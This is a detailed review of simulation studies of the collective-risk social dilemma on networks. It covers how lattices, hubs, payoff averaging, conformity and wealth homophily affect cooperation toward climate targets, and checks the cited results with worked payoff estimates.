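The function tanh rises from zero towards one, and h controls how sharply it rises. A target of 4.5 in practice requires all five members to cooperate. At that target, a group with four cooperators faces a risk of 5 per cent at h = 0.1, 38 per cent at h = 0.8 and almost 100 per cent at h = 10. A group with no cooperators faces a risk of 42 per cent at h = 0.1 and almost 100 per cent at the two higher values.

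At moderate targets, a sharper risk produced more cooperation. At very high targets, it did so only up to a point, with cooperators taking over at intermediate sharpness but dying out when the risk was very sharp. The straight border helps explain why. The next table applies it to the six cases that Chen and colleagues illustrate in detail, all with a contribution of 0.2, assuming that cooperators give up their contribution whether or not their group fails.

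| Target T | Sharpness h | Border cooperator earns | Border defector earns | Outcome of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.84 | 4.27 | Defectors take over |
| 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.14 | 1.46 | Both survive |
| 2.6 | 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | Both survive, with more cooperators |
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 3.51 | 3.52 | Defectors take over |
| 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.87 | 0.64 | Cooperators take over |
| 4.5 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Defectors take over |

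At h = 0.1, failure is too mild to give anyone much reason to contribute. At h = 10 and a target of 4.5, a border cooperator keeps the endowment in only one group, and its five contributions add up to exactly that amount. At h = 0.8, the three groups with four cooperators still keep their money 62 per cent of the time, which puts the border cooperator well ahead.

To track these changes, Chen and colleagues classified players as successful if they kept their money in at least three of their five groups, and as failed otherwise. At the moderate target, successful defectors survived only close to cooperators, whose contributions protected them. They stayed thinly spread because any area with too many defectors became unsafe. Failed defectors formed solid clusters. A sharper risk shrank these clusters from the edges, which raised cooperation, but it left the number of successful defectors almost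 unchanged.

At the high target, the outcome depended on the failed cooperators at the edge of each cooperative area. At h = 0.8 they did badly because they shared groups with defectors, but they did better than the defectors just outside the area. Some of those defectors copied them, and a failed cooperator whose neighbours had switched could become a successful one. The area grew this way until it covered the lattice. At h = 10, a player needed 12 cooperators around it to be safe in all five of its groups. Cooperators at the edge gained nothing from being close to the target, so they could not invade.

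Hagel and colleagues found that in single groups, a steep risk curve supports larger contributions at equilibrium. On a lattice, however, a cluster of contributors can grow only if others copy the players on its edge, who must do well enough to be copied but are the most likely to be in groups that narrowly miss the target. Chen and colleagues conclude that very ambitious targets call for some leniency towards groups that fall slightly short. Nobody can choose how sharp the risk is in a real climate, so this advice applies mainly to penalties that people design.

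These results also depend on what a cooperator loses in a failed group. In Santos and Pacheco's payoffs, a cooperator loses the contribution in addition to any loss from the disaster. *Risk-driven migration and the collective-risk social dilemma* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012), which models players who can move away from danger, instead applies the disaster loss to what players have left after contributing. If disaster is certain, everyone in a failed group then ends up with nothing, and chance determines which strategy spreads among them. With r = 1, this change would raise the straight-border limit on c from 0.6 to 0.75 for M = 3, and from 0.2 to 1 for M = 5. The group-failures paper's description of the game could fit either version. Defectors win there at the high target, which suggests Santos and Pacheco's version, since under the other a border cooperator would earn 0.8 and a border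 defector nothing.

### Having more to lose

Two papers from 2014 changed what players could lose. In *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), players can lose other property as well as their endowments. The paper's example is farmers on a river that floods. If they fail to build a dam, they lose the harvest and the flood also damages their houses and fields.

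In random groups, an asset of value a simply adds to what a player can lose. The condition for an interior equilibrium becomes Γ(x) = C/[r(a + B)], where C is the amount a cooperator contributes and B is the value of the endowment. A more valuable asset therefore lowers the tipping share and raises the lasting share, just as a higher risk does.

Chen and colleagues let players on a square lattice divide their assets among their five groups according to whether each group had succeeded in the previous round. An allocation strength of zero means an equal division, and a higher strength moves more of the assets into successful groups. At a risk of 0.2, for example, a failed group receives a third as much as a successful one when the strength is 5, and less than 4 per cent as much when it is 15.

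More assets led to more cooperation under every rule, but the best rule depended on the risk. In simulations with large assets, groups of five, a threshold of three and a contribution of a tenth of the endowment, the outcomes were as follows:

| Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Defectors always take over |
| 0.18 to 0.46 | Cooperation is highest at an intermediate allocation strength |
| 0.46 to 0.55 | Cooperation is highest when assets are divided equally |
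| Above 0.55 | Cooperators always take over |

When the risk is low, dividing property equally among groups hurts cooperators and defectors about equally, so defectors keep the advantage of not contributing. A moderate preference for successful groups helps cooperators inside clusters because they can keep most of their property safe, while defectors outside still have some of theirs in failing groups. If the preference is very strong, defectors near a cluster can move almost all their property into the groups that cooperators have made safe. When the risk is higher, equal division works best because it leaves defectors most exposed to losses. Fully selective allocation was never the best rule for the population, although it seems the most sensible choice for each individual. These effects depend on players having lasting groups to choose between, which they don't have in a randomly mixed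 population.

The simulations also test the border calculation. With no assets and a risk of 0.2, c/r is 0.5, which is too high for cooperation in random groups but below the straight-border limit of 0.6. Defectors took over the lattice under every allocation rule, which confirms that 0.6 is too high a limit when clusters have to grow from a random start. For groups of five that need three cooperators, the lattice may well extend the range of risks at which cooperation can survive, but by less than the straight-border calculation implies.

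### A pool that can run dry

*Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014) replaced the fixed endowment with a shared pool of resources for each group. In each round, every member takes up to a maximum amount from the pool, or an equal share if the pool is too small. Each cooperator then puts back one unit, which grows by a certain factor. If nobody contributes, the pool eventually runs out and the group loses everything.

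Cooperation survived only when this growth factor was neither too low nor too high, and when the pool was not too large to begin with. For example, if each member of a group of five can take up to 10 units, the group takes 50 units per round from a full pool. At a growth factor of 1, even five cooperators replace only five of those units. At a factor of 10, five cooperators replace exactly 50, so a single defector causes the pool to shrink. At a factor of 20, three cooperators put back 60 units, which is enough to sustain two defectors as well. A large initial pool has a similar effect, because defectors can draw on it until the cooperators nearby have disappeared.

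At the intermediate factor, cooperative areas with full pools expanded behind a strip of poorer cooperators. Chen and Perc call this strip a shield because it separated the rich cooperators from the defectors. The shield had many holes when the factor was 20. Much like the failed cooperators in the study of sharp and gradual risk, the cooperators in the strip lost out by sharing groups with defectors but kept the defectors away from the interior.

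Chen and Perc repeated the simulations with 10,000 players on a ring, on a lattice with groups of nine, and on a random network where each player formed one group with four others from anywhere in the population. They found the same pattern each time. They warn that thorough mixing could break up the clusters and favour defectors. But the random groups had no neighbourhoods where a solid cluster could form, so the pattern probably does not depend much on clusters.

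The payoffs may explain this result. Once a pool is below the level needed for full endowments, its members take out everything, so the next round's pool consists only of new contributions. At a growth factor of 10, each unit contributed then gives every member, including the contributor, two units in the following round. A player therefore gains by contributing even if nobody else does. Under these conditions the game has no success threshold and players don't need others to contribute first, so it provides little evidence on whether networks help groups coordinate.

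### When structure makes cooperation less stable

Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about networks. Their threshold game has the same equilibrium equation as the collective-risk game, with the cost-to-reward ratio in place of c/r. Populations of 300 played it in five arrangements: complete mixing, a random regular network, a ring in which players were tied to their nearest neighbours, a ring with a few additional long ties, and an artificial social network in which the number of ties varied from player to player.

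They measured the highest cost-to-reward ratio at which cooperation survived. Most kinds of network structure lowered this ratio. The random network sustained cooperation about as well as complete mixing for some group sizes, but cooperation became more fragile as ties became more local. Larger groups were also much less able to sustain cooperation. In the social networks, differences in average group size explained most of the variation.

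Mikkelsen and Bach think that a player in a highly local network behaves like a member of a much smaller population. To estimate the size of that population, they count the player's neighbours and neighbours' neighbours, then divide by one plus the network's clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of the same player are tied to each other. With groups of seven, a player on a random network has up to 36 such contacts and the clustering coefficient is close to zero, so the estimate is about 36. A player on the ring has only 12 contacts and the coefficient is 0.6, so the estimate is 7.5. Across their networks, this estimate correlated at 0.7 with the size of the mixed population that behaved most similarly.

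Small populations are at a disadvantage because chance can push a mixed population below its tipping share, and once everyone defects, cooperation cannot return because nobody plays a different strategy. Santos and Pacheco's small populations could recover because their players sometimes switched strategy by mistake.

The conflict with the lattice results may come partly from the copying rule. Each player in Mikkelsen and Bach's model has a probability of cooperating, and raises it if the cooperators they met earned more on average than the defectors they met, rather than copying individual neighbours. Inside a mostly cooperative area, the occasional defector does better than the cooperators, so the area tends to weaken from within, and a player on its edge cannot copy a successful cooperator. Adding random noise to the rule did not remove the difference between networks. Many of the results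 also come from a threshold of two, and Szolnoki and Perc found that cooperators have little reason to cluster when the threshold is low.

A further explanation is the game itself. Roca and colleagues compared lattices with random networks of the same degree in a wide range of two-player games. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Lattices with many triangles increased cooperation in this game under all four main copying rules they tested. In the snowdrift game, each player would rather leave the work to the other but would do it alone if necessary. Lattices often reduced cooperation in this game, but increased it when players always copied their most successful neighbour.

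The collective-risk game resembles the stag hunt when a group is far below its threshold and the snowdrift game when it is close. Fixed neighbours could therefore make cooperation easier to start but make the later mixture of cooperators and defectors less stable. Szolnoki and Perc's results for groups of 25 fit the first effect, and Mikkelsen and Bach's results for rings fit the second.

The choice of regular network seems to matter less than this difference between starting and lasting, at least when players copy individual neighbours. In games between pairs, Roca and colleagues found that a square lattice with four neighbours per player, which has no triangles, gave much the same results as a random network, but lattices with six or eight neighbours did not. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that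 triangles made a large difference to how random copying errors affected cooperation in games between pairs, but not in group games on the same networks. They attribute this to the indirect links that overlapping groups create.

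## Simulations with hubs: when some players belong to many more groups

No player has a special position in a regular network, but hubs make players unequal in two ways. The groups around hubs are much larger than most, which makes a fixed success threshold easier to reach there. A hub also plays far more games than its neighbours, and in most models its total payoff is far larger, which makes others more likely to copy it. Santos and Pacheco's study of hubs mainly measures the effect of unequal group sizes. Later simulations add hubs' influence on their neighbours, which depends heavily on how the model counts payoffs.

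### Large and small groups in one population

Santos and Pacheco compared a randomly mixed population of 500 players, in groups of seven, with scale-free networks of 500 players, where groups have seven members on average but vary widely in size. According to the standard formula for these networks, about 40 per cent of groups have the minimum of four members, another 20 per cent have five, and a few have dozens. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) describes the same mixture of many small groups and a few very large ones in other models that build groups from neighbourhoods.

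The comparison was made first with a threshold of three cooperators in every group, and then with a threshold of 3N/7 in a group of N players. When the risk was high, hubs clearly raised the lasting share and slightly lowered the tipping share. The effect was weaker when the threshold grew with group size.

Γ(x), the probability that a player's contribution decides whether the group succeeds, explains most of this. For a threshold of three, with c = 0.1 and r = 1, randomly formed groups of different sizes give:

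| Group size | Γ peaks when this share cooperates | Height of the peak | Tipping share | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 0.44 | 20% | 96% |
| 7 | 33% | 0.33 | 10% | 64% |
| 31 | 7% | 0.28 | 2% | 15% |

When 5 per cent of the population cooperates, a contribution is decisive 26 per cent of the time in a group of 31 but less than 1 per cent of the time in a group of four. At 80 per cent cooperation, it is decisive 38 per cent of the time in the group of four and practically never in the group of 31. In a network with both kinds of group, cooperators therefore benefit in the large groups when cooperation is rare and in the small groups when it is common.

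Averaging Γ over all the groups gives a rough estimate for the whole network. This estimate is not in the paper. Each group counts in proportion to its number of members, since a group of 31 adds 31 payoffs to the population's total. The estimate assumes that payoffs only weakly affect copying, and again uses c = 0.1 and r = 1.

| Population | Tipping share | Lasting share | Groups that succeed at the lasting share |
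|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups of 7, M = 3 | 10% | 64% | 94% |
| Scale-free network, M = 3 | 9% | 83% | 94% |
| Scale-free network, M = 3N/7 | 12% | 72% | 93% |

The first two rows reproduce Santos and Pacheco's main result. In the third, proportional thresholds weaken it because a group of 31 now needs 14 cooperators. A contribution there is decisive at most 15 per cent of the time, and this maximum occurs when 43 per cent of the population cooperates. Large groups therefore do little to help cooperators while they are rare, and in this estimate the tipping share is slightly higher than it is without hubs. The smallest groups need only two cooperators instead of three, which lowers their lasting share from 96 to 80 per cent.

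Hubs appear to help less when measured by the proportion of groups that succeed (last column) than by the lasting share of cooperators. With a fixed threshold, the share of cooperators rises from 64 to 83 per cent, but the proportion of groups that succeed stays the same. Most groups on the scale-free network have fewer than seven members, so the extra cooperators only make up for the stricter requirement these groups face. Santos and Pacheco conclude that networks of unequal groups improve the chances of reaching an overall cooperative state. Such networks probably do increase cooperation, but in these results they don't help more groups succeed.

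### What random placement leaves out

For each possible share of cooperators, Santos and Pacheco placed the cooperators on the network at random and added up every player's payoffs. They then calculated the average probability that a cooperator would copy a defector picked from anywhere in the population, and the probability of the reverse. They averaged over 20,000 random arrangements and ten networks, but did not follow a population on the network as it changed. The tipping and lasting shares are the points where the two probabilities are equal.

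This method scatters the cooperators afresh each time, which rules out clusters and makes hubs no more likely to cooperate than anyone else. Santos and Pacheco nevertheless explain their result partly by cooperating hubs, which earn a great deal and lead the members of small groups to cooperate too. That could well happen in a population where players copy their neighbours, but it cannot have produced their result. When anyone may copy anyone, a hub's neighbours are no more likely to copy it than distant players are.

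The method also explains the paper's puzzling remark that a lattice gives the same result as random mixing. If cooperators are scattered at random, every member of every group cooperates with the same probability, whatever the network looks like. A lattice also has no unequal groups, so it behaves like a randomly mixed population. In Szolnoki and Perc's lattice simulations, by contrast, cooperators had time to form clusters, which could succeed where a mixed population would have failed.

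### When neighbours copy the hubs

In 2008, Santos, Pacheco and a colleague had already put the ordinary public goods game on scale-free networks, with players copying their neighbours. Perc and colleagues explain that cooperators in that model either contributed a fixed amount to every game or split a fixed total equally among all their games. Hubs promoted cooperation under both rules, but splitting helped more, because a cooperating hub then contributed no more in total than any other cooperator and still received a share of the proceeds from dozens of games.

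*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) describes how hubs tend to end up as cooperators and stay that way. A hub usually earns more than its neighbours, so they tend to copy it. If it defects, they defect too, its groups run out of contributions, and its payoff falls until a neighbour can earn more. If it cooperates, its payoff rises as its neighbours follow.

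The advantage may be smaller than it first appeared. Manfredi and colleagues repeated the version with a fixed cost per game, using 1,000 players with four ties on average, and ran it for up to ten million rounds. The gap between the scale-free network and a ring, where everyone has four neighbours, tended to disappear in longer runs. When the pool was multiplied by three, both networks sometimes ended in complete defection and sometimes with a high level of cooperation.

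Galrinho (2021) applied the same approach to the collective-risk game in *Climate Action in a World of Complex Ties*, a master's thesis that Francisco Santos co-supervised. Her scale-free networks had 1,000 players and an average group size of seven. Half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. In each generation, 1,000 randomly chosen players had a chance to copy a neighbour under the imitation rule, comparing total payoffs from all their games. She measured group achievement after 100,000 generations.

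She also simulated regular networks with groups of 5, 8 and 12, in which half the members had to cooperate for the group to succeed. Nearly all groups succeeded when the risk was above 0.6, and cooperation died out when it was below 0.3. Smaller groups did better. In a separate comparison with an average group size of seven, scale-free networks had higher group achievement than regular ones mainly at risks below 0.4 and above 0.8. Proportional thresholds gave only slightly higher group achievement than a fixed threshold of three. This fits the estimate above, in which the two rules lead to different shares of cooperators but almost the same proportion of successful groups.

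The averages are misleading, however, because hardly any population on a scale-free network behaves like the average. Galrinho plotted ten separate runs at a risk of 0.5, and in each one either almost all groups succeeded or almost all failed. An average group achievement of 0.6 therefore means that almost all groups succeed in roughly six populations out of ten and almost all fail in the other four, not that 60 per cent of groups succeed in a typical population.

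The outcome of a run depended largely on what the hubs did at the start. Galrinho defined hubs as players with at least a third as many ties as the best-connected player. She started runs with half the whole population cooperating and the hubs either all cooperators or all defectors. The population could reach global cooperation at any level of risk when the hubs started as cooperators, but only at risks above 0.8 when they started as defectors.

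The payoffs show why. Take a hub with 60 neighbours, which plays 61 games, and one of its neighbours with only three ties, who plays four. With an endowment of 1 and c = 0.1, their total payoffs are:

| Player | Payoff at r = 0.5 | Payoff at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting hub, all 61 groups fail | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| Cooperating hub, all 61 groups succeed | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Cooperating neighbour, all four groups succeed | 3.6 | 3.6 |

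(The first and last rows could not both be true of direct neighbours, who share some groups, but they mark the limits of what each can earn.)

A defecting hub can thus cause all its groups to fail and still earn more than its neighbour possibly could. The neighbour will therefore copy the hub, which will almost never copy it back. In the ordinary public goods game, a hub surrounded by defectors earns nothing and eventually switches to cooperation. In the collective-risk game, it keeps 1 − r of its endowment in every failed game, which adds up to a lot unless the risk is close to 1. If a smaller hub plays 20 games and all of them fail, its total falls below 4, the most that a player in four games can earn, only when the risk exceeds 0.8. This is probably why defecting hubs blocked cooperation until the risk reached about 0.8.

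The same arithmetic favours cooperating hubs, even if there is no risk and contributions achieve nothing. A cooperating hub would still collect 54.9, while a defecting neighbour with three ties would collect only 4. The neighbour would switch to cooperating because of the hub's higher payoff, which comes from playing many games.

Galrinho's results hardly changed when she varied β, which controls how strongly payoffs affect copying, between 0.5 and 6. She suggests that this is because the payoffs are very unequal. When a hub's payoff differs from its neighbours' by 20 or 50 units, even a weak response to payoffs makes copying nearly certain.

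### Placing risk and wealth at the hubs

If hubs matter this much, the kind of player who occupies them should matter too. Galrinho gave half the population a risk of 0.5 + δ and the other half a risk of 0.5 − δ, which kept the average at 0.5. She assigned the higher risk to the half with the most ties, the half with the fewest, or players chosen at random.

Assigning the high risk to well-connected players raised group achievement steadily as δ grew, until every group succeeded at δ = 0.4, where the two risks are 0.9 and 0.1. Assigning it to peripheral players lowered group achievement. Random assignment raised achievement slightly, probably because a few hubs received the high risk by chance in some runs.

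Galrinho found that assigning a risk of 0.9 to only the two best-connected players was enough to bring group achievement close to 1. Keeping the average risk at 0.5 meant lowering everyone else's risk only from 0.5 to 0.499.

Galrinho takes this to mean that leaders who feel threatened cooperate and others follow. But the players in her model only compare payoffs and copy one another, so danger affects their choices indirectly. A high risk at the hubs seems to encourage cooperation because it removes the payoff advantage of hubs whose groups fail. In the example above, a defecting hub whose groups all fail earns 54.9 at a risk of 0.1, which no neighbour can match. At a risk of 0.9 it earns only 6.1, which a moderately successful neighbour with a few more ties can match. Galrinho's interpretation may still hold for real leaders, who can think ahead, but the simulations are not evidence for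 it.

In these runs the risk belonged to a person, who faced it in every game. Galrinho also tried attaching the risk to the game, so that all members of a group faced the risk of the player at its centre. She compares this to an agreement about a particular place, such as a fishery in the North Atlantic, where everyone who signs shares the same local danger. The results went in the same direction but were much weaker. If a hub has n neighbours, h of whom are in the high-risk half, its average risk is then

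[(0.5 + δ)(h + 1) + (0.5 − δ)(n − h)] / (n + 1)

When δ = 0.4, a hub with 60 neighbours, 20 of them in the high-risk half, faces an average risk of about 0.38 across its games, compared with 0.9 when risk is attached to the person. Most of a hub's games are centred on players with few ties, so attaching high risk to the hub's own game changes this average little.

Wealth had a smaller effect. Galrinho made 20 per cent of players rich and 80 per cent poor, keeping the average endowment at 1. At the greatest inequality she tested, a rich player had 2.25 and a poor one about 0.69. Cooperators contributed a tenth of their endowment, and groups had to raise a set sum of money instead of reaching a set number of cooperators. With the same risk of 0.5 for everyone, placing the rich at the hubs raised group achievement to about 0.65 at best, and placing them at the periphery reduced it. A rich hub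 makes its larger contribution in each of its many groups, while a rich player with three neighbours belongs to only four.

Galrinho then combined the two kinds of inequality by changing the risk of the seven best-connected players, a number inspired by the G7. When the hubs were rich, group achievement was nearly 0.9 if those seven had a risk of 0.7, but about 0.5 if they had a risk of 0.3. She thinks the low-risk case is closer to reality, since the countries that lead climate negotiations tend to be rich and relatively sheltered from the damage.

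The benefit of rich hubs disappeared when rich and poor cooperators contributed the same absolute amount. It grew when each group's target depended on its members' wealth. Wealth was very uneven between groups as well as between players. In one network at the greatest inequality, 777 of the 1,000 groups had less than the average amount available. Many of these groups could miss a target based on group size alone even if nearly all their members cooperated.

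### Does a hub deserve its influence?

All of these results about hubs as leaders rely on adding up each player's payoffs across games. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda objects that hubs in such models succeed because they have many ties rather than because they play well. He tested this by charging every player a fee h for each game.

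He used two-player games on networks of 5,000 players with eight ties on average. In the main one, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, which is more than 1, and every other payoff is zero. On a network where everyone had eight ties, the fee made no difference, since everybody paid the same total. On a scale-free network it made a very large one:

- Below a fee of about 0.24, hubs earned the most and spread cooperation, as in earlier studies.
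- Between 0.24 and 2, players with many ties earned less than players with few, and the direction of copying reversed. At a fee of 0.3, the scale-free network still produced more cooperation than the regular one for values of T up to 1.4. At 0.6 it did so only up to 1.1, and at 1 the advantage had gone.
- Above 2, players with few ties lost the least and kept their starting strategies for a very long time, in some cases for more than 300,000 generations. The scale-free network then seemed to have more cooperators, but only because defection had not finished spreading.

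Masuda found the same three ranges in the stag hunt, the two-player game that most resembles a group far below its success threshold.

The collective-risk game looks especially vulnerable to this objection because players receive a new endowment for every game they play. Suppose payoffs counted only what players lose, which is equivalent to charging a fee equal to the endowment for each game. A cooperating hub whose 61 groups all succeed would then have a payoff of −6.1, because it has paid 61 contributions. A defecting neighbour whose four groups all fail would have −3.6 at a risk of 0.9, so the hub would almost certainly copy the neighbour. Hubs would now copy their neighbours instead of being copied by them, even though the dilemma within each group is unchanged.

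The version with repeated endowments seems the less realistic of the two, since a country presumably does not acquire another economy each time it joins an agreement. Masuda makes a similar point about environmental problems, where players often have no choice about taking part and the best available result may only be the least bad one. Defenders of the models could reply that large, well-connected countries attract imitators, whatever the reason. That may be right, but then the modeller has assumed the influence of hubs, and the simulations cannot count as evidence for it.

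Another way to remove the advantage is to average each player's payoffs instead of adding them. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) shifted gradually from adding to averaging. As they did, the benefit of the scale-free network shrank until cooperation was no higher than on regular networks. Strategies spread from players with many ties to players with few when payoffs were added, but in the opposite direction when they were fully averaged.

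*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) reports the same contrast in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Adding payoffs produced much more cooperation than averaging them, with the largest difference on scale-free networks, and a scheme in between had a smaller effect. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), the gap between the two methods narrowed as the average number of ties rose, because cooperation fell when payoffs were added and rose when they were averaged. Players with few ties were also much more important to the spread of cooperation under averaging.

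These studies use simpler games, but averaging payoffs would probably have a similar effect on Galrinho's hubs. At a risk of 0.5, a defecting hub whose groups all fail would average 0.5, while a neighbour who cooperates in four successful groups would average 0.9, so the hub could learn from its neighbour. Hubs would also lose the power to spread cooperation where there is no risk, because a cooperating hub's average of 0.9 would be less than a defector's 1.

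The effect of unequal group sizes is more robust. Repeating the estimate for Santos and Pacheco's network with averaged payoffs and a threshold of three in every group gives a tipping share of 10 per cent and a lasting share of 85 per cent. This estimate ignores any tendency for hubs to have ties to each other. The small reduction in the tipping share disappears, but the lasting share is still about 20 points higher than in equal groups of seven. This increase comes from the many small groups, where contributions remain decisive even when most people cooperate, and doesn't depend on people treating the hubs as role models.

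Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, find something similar in the ordinary public goods game. They average payoffs and derive exact conditions for cooperation when payoffs only slightly affect copying. Their clearest example is a star, in which every other player is tied only to a central hub. Each outer player belongs to two groups: a pair with the hub, and the large group that contains everybody. A cooperator contributes one unit to each. The pair returns half of the multiplied contribution to the player who made it, while the large group returns the same amount to cooperators and defectors. With a multiplier m, an outer cooperator therefore does better than an outer defector if m/2 is greater than 2, so cooperation is favoured when m exceeds 4, however large the star. On a square lattice with groups of nine, the multiplier has to exceed about 5.8 under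 the same copying rule. This calculation for the star does not use the hub's own payoff, and the hub's many ties help because they place every other player in a very small group.

Making ties more unequal can also hinder cooperation. On scale-free networks of 100 players, Wang and Su found that greater inequality at first slightly lowered the multiplier needed for cooperation, then raised it. They also found that when each player's payoffs are added up, stars joined at their hubs can favour cooperation at any multiplier above 1, meaning whenever a contribution produces more than was put in. This again suggests that the way payoffs are counted matters a lot.

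So far, players with more ties have also been at the centre of larger groups. Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, separated the two by giving every group the same size (three, four or five members) and varying only how many groups each player joined. They simulated 5,000 players in the ordinary public goods game with added payoffs. When cooperators paid a fixed amount per game, as they do in the collective-risk models above, populations with hubs cooperated clearly less than populations where most players belonged to a similar number of groups. They conclude that the benefit in the 2008 model came from combining unequal memberships with unequal group sizes.

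The effect of hubs depended on how cooperators contributed and how players copied one another. When cooperators split a fixed total among their games, hubs let cooperation begin at a multiplier of about a fifth of the group size instead of half, but full cooperation was harder to reach in groups of four and five. Under a different copying rule, in which players choose whom to copy in proportion to payoffs, hubs made no difference if the cost per game was fixed. Adding payoffs is therefore not enough to make hubs helpful, and a model based on real groups instead of neighbourhoods may show no advantage from them.

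### Hubs that follow the crowd

Even with added payoffs, hubs can lead only if they ignore the players around them. Manfredi and colleagues, whose 2026 study uses the ordinary public goods game, asked what happens when players also care about fitting in. Player i picks a neighbour j and copies j's strategy with probability

αp + (1 − α)s

Here p depends on how much more j earns than i, and is zero if j earns no more. The term s is the share of i's neighbourhood, including i, that already uses j's strategy. The weight α is fixed for each player but differs between players. A player with α = 1 responds only to payoffs, while one with α close to 0 responds almost only to the majority.

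When players compare only payoffs, a cooperating hub almost never copies a defecting neighbour because it earns more than its neighbours do. Conformity removes this protection. If a hub has 60 neighbours, half of them defectors, and gives equal weight to payoffs and conformity, it has a 50% chance of picking a defector in each round. It then copies that defector with a probability of about 25%, however little the defector earns. If its neighbours did not change, the hub would therefore keep its strategy for only about eight rounds on average.

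Manfredi and colleagues compared three levels of conformity on three networks, starting each run with half the players cooperating. When most players cared mainly about payoffs, with an average α of about 0.9, cooperation on the scale-free network was much the same as without conformity. When α was spread evenly between 0 and 1, cooperation on that network was far lower than without conformity at a multiplier of 3 and matched it only at a multiplier of 5. When most players were strong conformists, with an average α of about 0.1, roughly half the runs ended in full cooperation at any multiplier of 3 or more, so raising the multiplier further barely helped. Strong conformity preserved some cooperation at multipliers of 1 and 2, where cooperation would have died out if players had considered only payoffs.

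On the ring, conformity had the opposite effect. Players inside a cluster of cooperators had cooperating neighbours on both sides, which made them less likely to switch to defection, while isolated defectors who had been benefiting from the cluster's contributions came under pressure to cooperate. With strong conformity, every population on the ring reached full cooperation at multipliers of 3 and above. On a third network, a ring with 5 per cent of its ties moved to random players, average cooperation barely changed.

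Conformity can thus more than cancel the benefit of unequal ties, at least in this game. The same might happen in the collective-risk game, where large payoffs also kept Galrinho's hubs cooperating. But a success threshold could change the outcome, since one hub's switch can make many small groups fail at once. Manfredi and colleagues also cite earlier work on two-player games in which scale-free networks can avoid this harm if players with more ties conform less.

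## Who copies whom, and ties that can change

In the hub models, players copy the same neighbours who share their losses. A modeller can separate these two relations by forming groups at random and restricting only who copies whom. Wealth is an obvious basis for the restriction, since rich and poor countries take part in the same negotiations but may mostly copy countries like themselves.

### Rich and poor who copy their own class

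Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues (2014), in *Climate policies under wealth inequality*, built a model of this kind with a fixed risk. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, kept its main features and let the risk change with behaviour. A fifth of the players are rich, and all cooperators pay a tenth of their endowment:

| | Rich | Poor |
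|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 40 | 160 |
| Endowment | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Contribution | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Random groups of six have to collect 0.3, three times the average contribution. A rich cooperator contributes four times as much as a poor one, so one of each is enough. About a quarter of groups have no rich member, and these succeed only if at least five of the six contribute.

Who copies whom depends on homophily, h, the tendency to compare oneself with members of one's own class. When a player picks someone to compare with, members of the same class have a weight of 1 and members of the other class a weight of 1 − h. At h = 0, a poor player picks a rich one about 20 per cent of the time. This falls to 11 per cent at h = 0.5 and 7 per cent at h = 0.7. At h = 1, the classes never copy each other.

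Vasconcelos and colleagues found more cooperation in an unequal population than in an equal one when the rich and poor could copy each other. The rich generally contributed more than the poor and often made up the shortfall. When people mostly copied others of their own wealth class (strong homophily), the contributions of the poor could collapse.

In the 2024 version, the risk is

r = (1 − η)^σ

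where η is the fraction of groups that would succeed at the current level of cooperation. Pacheco and Santos mostly use σ = 0.5, so the risk is 0.71 when half the groups succeed and 0.4 when 84 per cent do. With open copying, about 83 per cent of the rich and 78 per cent of the poor contributed, and group achievement was 84 per cent. At h = 0.5 it was very slightly higher. At h = 1 it had fallen by a quarter, because only about 25 per cent of the poor still contributed, although nearly all the rich did.

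Neither paper calculates the individual incentives behind this result, but the payoffs allow a rough estimate. With open copying, a rich player's contribution decides whether the group succeeds if the others have given the equivalent of one to four poor contributions, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. A poor player's contribution is decisive only if the others have given the equivalent of exactly four, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. At a risk of 0.4, a rich player's expected return from contributing is therefore slightly more than the contribution, while a poor player's is about two thirds of it.

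The poor contribute anyway because they copy the rich. A poor defector who meets a rich cooperator copies it about 99 times in 100, because the cooperator earns so much more. Rich players almost never copy poor ones, so behaviour passes from the rich to the poor. Even the 7 per cent of comparisons left at h = 0.7 seem to be enough, since Pacheco and Santos found that overall cooperation held up until h reached about that value.

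At h = 1 this influence is gone, and poor players compare themselves only with each other. Fewer of them contribute, until contributions are rare enough for each to be worth what it costs. If all the rich contribute, the share settles at about one poor player in five. Random changes of strategy would raise it a little, towards the 25 per cent in the simulations. The rich now have more reason to contribute than before. At a risk of about 0.6, their contributions are decisive about 38 per cent of the time and are worth more than twice what they cost.

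The changing risk limits the fall in contributions from poor players. As groups fail, the risk grows and some poor players find it worth contributing again. If the risk stayed at 0.3, the same calculation would have only one poor player in 20 contributing, compared with more than a quarter at a fixed risk of 0.9.

Pacheco and Santos call it counterintuitive that cooperation settles where the risk is below 10 per cent. This figure is hard to reconcile with their own formula, which gives a risk of about 40 per cent at the group achievement they report, or with the game, since nobody can gain by giving up a tenth of an endowment to remove a risk smaller than a tenth. The outcome looks less surprising at 40 per cent, particularly as they found that similar results needed a fixed risk of more than 25 per cent.

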